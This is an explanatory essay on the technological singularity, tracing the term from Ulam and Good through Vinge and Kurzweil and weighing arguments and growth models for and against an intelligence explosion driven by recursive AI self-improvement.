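# The singularity: technical prediction or value-laden vision of the future

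## What do people mean by "the singularity"?

The technological singularity, or simply the singularity, is a hypothetical break in human history caused by advancing technology. In the most discussed version, engineers build machines more intelligent than any human, those machines design better ones, and the world soon changes so much that past experience is no longer a guide. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. Some people who expect the singularity fear human extinction, while others hope for abundance, an end to ageing and a merger of human minds with machines.

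People disagree about what kind of idea the singularity is, because the forecast so often comes with hopes. It may be a technical prediction, meaning a claim about what will happen under stated conditions, which observation could count for or against. Or it may be a value-laden vision of the future, which depends, openly or not, on judgements about what is good, bad or important.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three kinds of claim. "Before 2050 machines will design better computers than human engineers can" is descriptive, since it is true or false regardless of what anyone wants. "A world full of such machines would be a wonderful place to live" is evaluative. "Governments should slow the research down" is prescriptive, since it concerns what people ought to do. Two people can agree on the forecast and still disagree about whether to welcome it, and a forecast can't justify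 a prescription without a view about which outcomes are worth having. The philosopher David Chalmers separates these questions in *The Singularity* (2010). He first asks whether there is good reason to expect runaway machine intelligence, and only then how people might raise the chances of a good outcome. He adds that judging whether the outcome would be good requires thinking about how intelligence relates to value.

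### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often because its value would have to be infinite. A simple case is

1/(T − t)

where t is the present date and T is some fixed date in the future. With time measured in years, the value is 1 a year before T, 12 a month before, and 365 on the day before. At t = T one would have to divide by zero, and the expression has no value at all. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time that remains. An exponential curve behaves differently. It doubles at regular intervals, and although it becomes enormous, it has an ordinary finite value on every date.

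A quantity follows the runaway curve when it feeds its own growth strongly enough. If x grows at a rate proportional to x, the result is an exponential. If the rate is proportional to x², the solution has the form 1/(T − t), which goes to infinity at the definite date T. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collects models of this sort, including a well-known one by the economist Michael Kremer. In Kremer's model, more people produce more inventions, inventions build on earlier inventions, and better technology feeds more people, since income per head stays at subsistence. Population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its square and becomes infinite on a particular date. Actual population growth fell away from that kind of curve in the 1970s. Sandberg points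 out that a model can fit for a long time and then leave the range in which it applies. On this view, the infinity in the equation is a sign that the process must change its character somewhere near that date.

Chalmers gives the corresponding case for machines. Suppose a machine needs two years to design a successor that runs twice as fast. The successor needs one year for the next design, and the one after that needs six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Chalmers acknowledges that physical law rules out continuing the series for ever, and his own argument does not rely on this very strict sense of "singularity". Sandberg found hardly anyone who thought infinite progress plausible, and he complains that critics have dismissed the whole idea as unphysical because of its name.

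The best-known singularity in physics lies at the centre of a black hole, where the equations of gravity give infinite density and are no longer usable. It is surrounded by the event horizon, a boundary from inside which not even light escapes, so nobody outside can observe what happens within. Amnon Eden, who led a London think tank called the Sapience Project, holds that the technological use of the word came from black hole physics and not from mathematics. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, calls the black hole its central metaphor. The metaphor implies that familiar laws stop applying at a certain point and that observers on the near side cannot see past it, but not whether the far side is pleasant. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, counted this among the metaphor's attractions for futurists, because it hides the distracting question of how good the event would be for you.

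### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technology is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

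The remark is a single sentence, in Ulam's words and with no date for the conversation. It does not mention machine intelligence. The sentence just before it describes von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about abstract science, so the conversation was about what humanity will value. Ulam seems to have been content with his wording. Letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that he sent the physicist Robert Oppenheimer a draft in December 1957, which he described as written in haste. The draft already contained the remark about a singularity, and he left it unchanged while he revised phrases around it.

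Von Neumann's own meaning is less clear. On the next page of the obituary, Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation is a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known, and a singularity is a point where the extension can fail. Von Neumann's remark may therefore have been about the limits of projecting history forward, but this is a guess, since Ulam does not make the connection. Ulam also records that von Neumann's forecasts of the Second World War were mostly right, but that he wrongly feared another calamity would follow almost immediately.

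Later writers made von Neumann's remark more definite than it was in Ulam's report. According to Eden, von Neumann "forecasted the arrival" of the singularity, but Ulam wrote only that progress appeared to be approaching one. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea, read the remark as a claim that progress is exponential, although Ulam described only acceleration, which need not be exponential.

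The statistician I. J. Good made the link to machines, though he did not use the word "singularity", as Danaylov (2012) notes in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, Good (1966) described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at all intellectual work designs machines better than itself. Good's paper opens by stating, before any forecast, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. This is strictly a descriptive claim about what survival requires, but it becomes a recommendation for any reader who wants humanity to survive. Good also questioned whether he could guess what principles later machines would devise, which anticipates the idea that people cannot foresee the future beyond such machines.

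Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. In the passage, which Danaylov reproduces, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole. He complained, partly as a writer, that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In the magazine *Wired* in 1995, he gave the same reason for the name, saying that things beyond that point are "completely unknowable". Elon University keeps those remarks in its collection of early predictions about the internet.

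Vinge's best-known statement of the idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. In it he named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close connections between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He believed von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress. Vinge himself considered the creation of superhuman minds essential to the singularity, and thought that without it the world would merely get a glut of technical riches.

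All three kinds of claim occur in that paper, and they are easy to separate. The descriptive claim is that Vinge would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The evaluative claim is that the era after humanity could be "pretty bad", with extinction one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening. His prescriptions include several research projects for raising human intelligence with machines, one of which was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He thought that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible at all, but that people could still influence the conditions in which it began. He also expressed hopes. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of the same essay, the best future he could imagine is one where humans become their own successors and immortality is within reach. He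 doubted that even this would be simple, since a mind that never grew would after a few thousand years resemble a repeating tape loop. The forecast of 2005 to 2030 can be tested without accepting any of these judgements.

Kurzweil's definition is harder to separate from his values. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He calls this period "neither utopian nor dystopian". Two pages later he promises that people will live as long as they want and gain power over their fates, and he describes much human thought as derivative and petty. A reader who shares none of these attitudes could still accept the definition and reject the rest of the chapter. In a set of questions and answers for the book, however, Kurzweil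 includes the benefits in the definition itself. Asked what the singularity is, he gives a forecast about machine intelligence and then describes tiny robots in the body and the environment that overcome pollution and poverty and greatly lengthen life.

Kurzweil writes that growth rates will remain finite and will only look like a rupture in history, at least to human beings who have not enhanced themselves. His singularity, the most famous one, is therefore not a singularity in the strict sense of 1/(T − t), which grows without limit as t approaches T.

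### Three schools that do not agree

By 2007 the word had enough different meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, tried to sort them. On the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he distinguished three schools and gave each a fairly cautious "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

The school of accelerating change, which he associates with Kurzweil, argues that technology helps produce more technology, so we should expect more change than we have seen in the past. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely.

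The core claim of the event horizon school, which he traces to Vinge, is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything so far. In the strong form, proponents argue that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent, just as nobody can predict the next move of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing at its level. They conclude that the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable. Other writers call this the prediction horizon.

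The intelligence explosion school, in which Yudkowsky places Good and himself, starts from the idea that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, and that the process reaches superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the human level, before it meets physical limits.

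Although the core claims support one another, Yudkowsky argues that the strong ones conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend today's trend in computer hardware past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict a figure for 2099. If the future after that arrival is absolutely unpredictable, the figure is worthless. If an intelligence explosion is under way, the figure is far too low, because the trend came from designers who thought at the speed of neurons, and the new designers think at the speed of transistors. The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because anyone who asserts that the process will reach superintelligence is making a prediction about a period that is supposedly impossible to predict.

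Of the three strong claims, absolute unpredictability looks the weakest. A spectator who cannot predict a grandmaster's next move can still predict that the grandmaster will win. The claim would also leave no basis for hope or fear, since nobody could know whether what comes after superintelligence will be good or bad. Vinge did not apply it consistently, because he described an opaque wall across the future and then discussed the niches that near-human minds might occupy beyond it. Yudkowsky's label for Vinge, the event horizon school, may be too narrow. Danaylov thinks Vinge belongs equally to the intelligence explosion school, and Sandberg finds several meanings of "singularity" in Vinge's 1993 essay.

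Yudkowsky lists one further meaning, with open irritation, which he calls "apocalyptism". This is the vague impression that some odd people expect something enormous and technological to happen, and that this is a religion for computer enthusiasts. The three schools each have a thesis about the future, while apocalyptism is a judgement on the people who hold one.

### Nine meanings and what they take for granted

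Sandberg listed nine meanings that he had found in the literature. Broadly, six concern growth, one concerns foresight, and two concern the appearance of a new form of life or mind.

| Subject | Meaning | What it asserts | Is there an evaluation in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | No, once someone names the quantity |
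| Growth | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Only in "better", which can mean faster or cheaper |
| Growth | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems produce still smarter ones in a strong feedback loop | Only in "smarter", which needs a measure |
| Growth | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | In the name; the mechanism is neutral |
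| Growth | Inflexion point | Growth passes from speeding up to slowing down | No |
| Growth | Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | Only in "progress" |
| Foresight | Prediction horizon | Present knowledge cannot reveal what follows | No |
| New life | Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come into being | Only in "smarter" |
| New life | Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, for instance posthumans succeeding humans | Not as stated, though talk of "higher" levels invites one |

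None of the nine definitions requires the outcome to be good. Where a definition seems to include a value judgment, the judgment usually comes from a comparative adjective. In most rows, a measurement such as computations per second per dollar can replace the adjective, though "smarter" is harder to replace than "faster". Chalmers grants that his argument treats intelligence as something real, which one system can have more of than another, and he allows that someone might deny both points.

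The table also leaves out differences that matter when checking a forecast. Sandberg notes that a singularity may be local, with a single system or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy speeding up together. It may run on the timescale of computers or of history. Some writers mean a single event, and others mean a long trend. If two people both predict an intelligence explosion, one may expect it to take a few days in one laboratory while the other expects it to take several decades across the world.

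### A common core and two scenarios

Eden thinks the word "singularity" refers to something definite despite its many meanings, because every careful description of a singularity by the middle of the twenty-first century has three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is growth at an increasing pace in some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond the human range that a measure such as IQ is no longer informative.

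The formula does not cover everything in Sandberg's list, since an inflexion point or a complexity disaster could come without superintelligence. It does fit the claims that people now argue about. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic, builds on an earlier version of the formula in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The paper defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. This definition does not mention benefit or harm, so people can state or attack the hypothesis without taking a view on either.

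Discontinuity is the element that comes closest to a value judgement, because somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to count as a break. Eden gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may well be the next step in evolution. Chaisson denies that this step would be a discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale it would be no more important than earlier increases in complexity. It is hard to see what measurement would settle his disagreement with those who call it a singularity, since a change could be a break on the scale of human history but not on the scale of the cosmos, and both sides could be right by their own standards.

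Eden then distinguishes two scenarios. In the first, machines become superintelligent while people stay as they are, which writers usually treat as a threat, possibly to human existence. In the second, technology amplifies human minds and merges with human bodies, and the superintelligent beings are people's own descendants, free of disease, ageing and hunger. Writers usually treat this as a triumph. Eden complains that newspapers confuse the two scenarios and so use one word for both the worst event in human history and the most magnificent.

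The division is useful, but either scenario can inspire both fear and hope. Chalmers writes that an explosion of machine intelligence could cure all known diseases and end poverty, but could also end the human race. Vinge preferred to study the amplification of human minds because he hoped it would be safer, but he came away uneasy. He wrote in *Technological Singularity* that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because humans have inherited the effects of millions of years of deadly competition. A mind that engineers built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human one.

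## What does the intelligence explosion hypothesis predict, and how does the argument work?

The intelligence explosion hypothesis predicts that once machines are better than people at designing machines, machine intelligence will quickly rise far above the human level. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. Philosophers and economists have studied at length when such a loop would keep accelerating and when it would stall.

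Good's original argument starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

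By definition, a machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. But the definition leaves open how large each improvement would be. A machine could outdo every human engineer and still design only a slightly better successor, and each later improvement could be smaller than the last. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this requires a further premise about the size of the improvements.

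### Chalmers's version, premise by premise

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that critics would have to say which step they reject. In his terminology, "AI" means artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human, and "AI+" means artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In slightly simplified wording, the argument runs:

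1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so the conclusion allows a few centuries in all. He thinks "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but he prefers a claim that is easier to defend.

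A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on the research, and a general loss of interest in it. If nothing could be much more intelligent than a human, that limit would not count as a defeater, because the capacity would never have existed. Without this restriction, the argument would amount to little more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Chalmers admits that some cases, such as a shortage of resources, could be classified either way.

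Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey natural laws, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers reply that the brain does things no computer can do, or that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers answers that the machine need not be a conventional computer, and that the argument needs only intelligent behaviour, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

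The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain into a computer is not extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. A critic could object to the premise by suggesting that human intelligence happens to be at or near the highest level anyone can build. Chalmers acknowledges this possibility but finds it implausible.

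Chalmers's third premise, the proportionality thesis, supplies what is missing from Good's argument. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, even an endless series of generations stops about 21% above the starting point, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one.

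Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and another ability that people care about and that rises with it. Critics can therefore also question the link between the two, because programming skill might explode without bringing, for instance, any skill at making peace. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will choose not to continue.

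### Faster machines and smarter machines

An intelligence explosion is different from a speed explosion, in which machines do the same thinking in less and less time. Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, and he points out that either explosion could happen without the other. Each generation of machines might be much more intelligent than the last but take just as long to design its successor. Or machines might become a million times faster without having any kind of idea their predecessors couldn't have had.

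The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument for a speed explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a compact version in 1996. Yudkowsky assumes that computing speed doubles after every two subjective years of work, meaning two years as the designers experience them. Each doubling also makes the designers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as much calendar time. This gives the series in Chalmers's example, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ years and so on, which adds up to four years. After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as they were at the start, and about a day and a half of the four years remains.

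In Solomonoff's own model, as Sandberg describes it, spending on machines enlarges a research community of humans and machines, and the time needed to double computing power per dollar shrinks in proportion as the community grows. If that doubling time is four years at the start, the model goes to infinity in under five years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Lower spending delays the outcome but does not prevent it, because the model assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress. Most of the later debate is about that assumption.

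### An equation for runaway growth

Economists have a simple way to relax it. Let A stand for the level of some capability and A′ for the rate at which it is rising. The equation is

A′ = gA^φ

where g sets the overall pace. The exponent φ (the Greek letter phi) is the returns parameter, which says how strongly existing capability speeds up further improvement. If φ is 0, capability has no effect on the pace, and A rises by the same amount every year. If φ is 1, doubling A doubles the pace.

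Suppose A starts at 1 and g is 0.5 a year, so capability initially grows at a rate of 50% a year whatever the value of φ. After t years, A is (1 + t/4)² for φ = 0.5, e^(t/2) for φ = 1 and 1/(1 − t/4)² for φ = 1.5.

| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

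With φ at 0.5, capability rises fourfold in four years. With φ at 1, it grows exponentially and rises 7.4-fold over the same period. With φ at 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and capability goes to infinity at the end of year four. Yudkowsky's sum, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, corresponds to φ = 2. After one year, the values in the three columns are still too close for a rough measurement to distinguish.

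In AI research φ is the result of two opposing effects, and a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 keeps them separate. In this model progress depends on the number of researchers, raised to a power λ. This power is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Progress also becomes harder as knowledge grows, since people find the easy ideas first, and a second number, β, measures how quickly this happens. Now suppose the researchers are AI programs running on a fixed stock of chips, and A is the efficiency of those programs. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers that the chips can run. Putting this into Jones's model gives

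φ = 1 + λ − β

so φ is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. In words, growth runs away if the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3, then φ is 1.5. If β is 1.3 instead, φ is 0.5. The model describes programs that become cheaper to run and not more intelligent, so strictly speaking it predicts an explosion in the quantity of AI labour. Programs that also became more intelligent might progress faster.

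Physical limits would stop the last of these curves short of infinity. Chips need energy and are made of atoms, and signals cannot travel faster than light. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading into space at the speed of light would gain room only as the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. Growth would therefore have to follow a different pattern before the date at which the equation reaches infinity. But if a physical limit stopped A at 1,600 in the last column of the table, the equation would still be right for all but the last five weeks of the four years.

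Infinity can also come from the choice of measure. When a system stops making mistakes, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but its success rate is only 100%.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in steps, because they have to train each model before they can use it to build the next. The philosopher Toby Ord examines the difference this makes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

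Suppose each generation takes one year and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but capability remains finite in every year. Under the continuous version of the same rule, A′ = A², capability goes to infinity after one year.

A curve that goes to infinity at a definite date has a vertical asymptote, a line it approaches but never crosses. For a series of steps to produce one, infinitely many steps must fit in before that date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. Generations lasting 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to 2 years, but generations lasting 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on add up to an unlimited total, so the date never comes. If each generation takes half as long as the last, adding the same small amount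 at each step is enough to produce an asymptote. If the generation time stays above some minimum, even large steps cannot produce one.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way to print chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a system capable, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

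He also points out that the standard equation omits growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. At φ = 1 the equation gives an exponential, and at any higher value it gives a vertical asymptote, although at φ = 1.001, with the starting values in the table, reaching it would take 2,000 years. The rule A′ = A log A gives one example of the omitted kind, double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Such cases are rare in continuous models, but when improvement comes in steps with a minimum length, we should expect them whenever returns are strong enough.

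On this account, a plausible explosion has several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. When generation times can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster, until capability levels off near some limit. That limit might be well below the best possible intelligence, for instance if neural networks or silicon chips turn out to be a poor way of reaching it. Ord does not find this reassuring, because even AI that only made research ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year.

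### Software, chips and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divide the feedback loop into three, according to what the AI improves. In the software loop, AI systems improve training methods, data and algorithms, which produce better AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the design and research work of semiconductor companies, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine materials and build factories to produce more chips.

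The authors estimate how strong each loop is and how far it could go. They measure the distance in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the software's efficiency.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it alone could keep progress accelerating | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to put new designs into production | About 65% | A further million-fold |
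| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | A further 100,000-fold, and more with solar power from space |

Davidson and colleagues based these percentages on their own judgement and set aside human obstacles such as regulation and war. They expect automation to reach software first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies own the data about it. The loops would then add to one another, so if software alone is too weak to cause acceleration, software and chip technology together might be enough. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% with those two loops and about 90% with all three.

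The software feedback loop has the shortest delays but is the least likely to sustain itself. An explosion that surprised the world within months would have to come mainly from software, and the odds of that loop sustaining itself are about even. A loop that included factories and robots is more likely to accelerate eventually, but people could see the factories being built. Someone can therefore be confident that an intelligence explosion will happen without expecting it to be sudden.

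For software, the central estimate is that doubling the cognitive work put into research produces 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1, which is the same condition as φ above 1 in the growth equation. The central estimate is slightly above that threshold, but the range extends well to either side of it.

### Are ideas running out?

*Against the singularity hypothesis* is the most detailed attack on these growth assumptions. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but asks why anyone should expect an intelligence explosion to follow. One of his targets is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad objects that fast growth usually slows, as human population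 growth did. A 1960 calculation projected an infinite population by 2026, but the population is now likely to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's first specific reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. In computer hardware, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. But between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by adding more people and money. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would have the same trouble, because easy discoveries run out no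 matter who is looking for them.

The figures for chips are less damaging to the hypothesis than they look. At one doubling every two years, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is a little more than four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of output. Davidson and colleagues also give a figure of five for hardware research, measured as computing power per dollar. Ideas became much harder to find, but returns were still well above the threshold for an explosion. Continued progress depends on effort growing fast enough, and in an intelligence explosion the output of the research would supply that effort. Davidson and colleagues expect the figure of five to fall as chips approach physical limits, and they say it would be lower if effort included only thinking and not equipment.

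Thorstad replies that an increase in transistors does not imply a proportional increase in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds hard to believe. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

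Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale. Chess and Go players are rated in Elo points, and Ord observes that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. If a program gains the same number of points every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by a constant factor each year, so its progress is linear in Elo but exponential in those odds. Thorstad's point still holds in a narrower form, because anyone who forecasts an explosion in "intelligence" has to choose a measure and then show that gains on it make machines better at AI research.

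### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's other main argument is that one slow step can hold up an entire process. If nine-tenths of the work in a task becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole task is only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow tenth might be building power stations or waiting for experiments to finish. Physical limits are a further obstacle, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.

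A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, but it would happen once rather than compound. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of computing power on the tasks it has taken over. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still left to humans eventually limit how fast research can go. To avoid this limit, each generation of AI has to take over tasks that the last one could not do.

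Economists discuss computing power more than any other bottleneck. AI companies need chips to train models, run them and test new ideas in experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats each use as a separate possible constraint. How much a shortage would matter depends on whether more thinking can substitute for more chips. If clever researchers can learn as much from ten small experiments as from one large one, a fixed stock of chips is not a serious obstacle. If they need the large experiment, extra researchers will have to wait for results.

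In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for computing power. In their baseline model the two were strong substitutes, so recursive self-improvement could speed up without more chips. But they warn that computing power could remain a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models. They had limited data on what companies spend on computing and wages, and their result is very sensitive to assumptions about how AI research works.

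The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that progress is also constrained by a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. A company can make twice as many cars by doubling its workers and machines, but if it doubles its researchers, they may just make the same discovery twice. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers need ways to divide the work and combine what they find. In the standard models, progress can become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly technology raises the ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of researchers, the usual explosion follows. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in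 general, the explosion is slower. If it only keeps up with ordinary growth, AI may raise the growth rate once without setting off an explosion. Trammell thinks that some kind of explosion is still probable, but that nobody has measured how quickly technology raises the ceiling.

A further objection is that a thousand copies of an AI are not like a thousand scientists, because they all share the same blind spots. A reader raised this in an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the hypothesis that Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote. Davidson's co-author replied that a company that could copy a talented researcher called Ava would not have to hire less and less able people as it grew, and that the copies could retrain and come up with ideas of their own. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would fall into groupthink.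 Trammell thinks that today's AI systems are less varied than human teams, but that engineers should eventually be able to make them more varied.

A growth model that includes several of these effects still produces an explosion under some assumptions. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one field raises productivity in others and greater wealth pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this as long as AI took over new tasks fast enough. Thorstad doubts that this condition would hold, so the simulation is better evidence about what an explosion requires than about whether one will happen.

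### How much of the hypothesis is left?

Thorstad also argues that the philosophical defences of the hypothesis are thin. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers remarked that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing's work led to the computer while most people design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so a more intelligent person is not necessarily better at design.

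Bostrom's defence treats the speed of progress as the effort going into improvement divided by the difficulty of further improvement. He describes several ways the difficulty might stay low, such as training a system on far more text. Thorstad accepts that some of these are plausible but thinks each would give a burst of progress and then run out.

This is a strong reply to Chalmers and Bostrom, though it has a limit that applies to both sides. Ord shows that no measurement of returns over a limited period can settle whether growth will go to infinity, because that depends on returns at levels nobody has reached. Thorstad's objection to one data point about Turing therefore also applies to projections from the past decline in research productivity, though such evidence can still shift the odds.

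Defenders have responded partly by claiming less. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend, although it also presents evidence that strong growth is plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it remains credible that recursive self-improvement could change what AI systems can do, within a short time and in ways that matter for safety.

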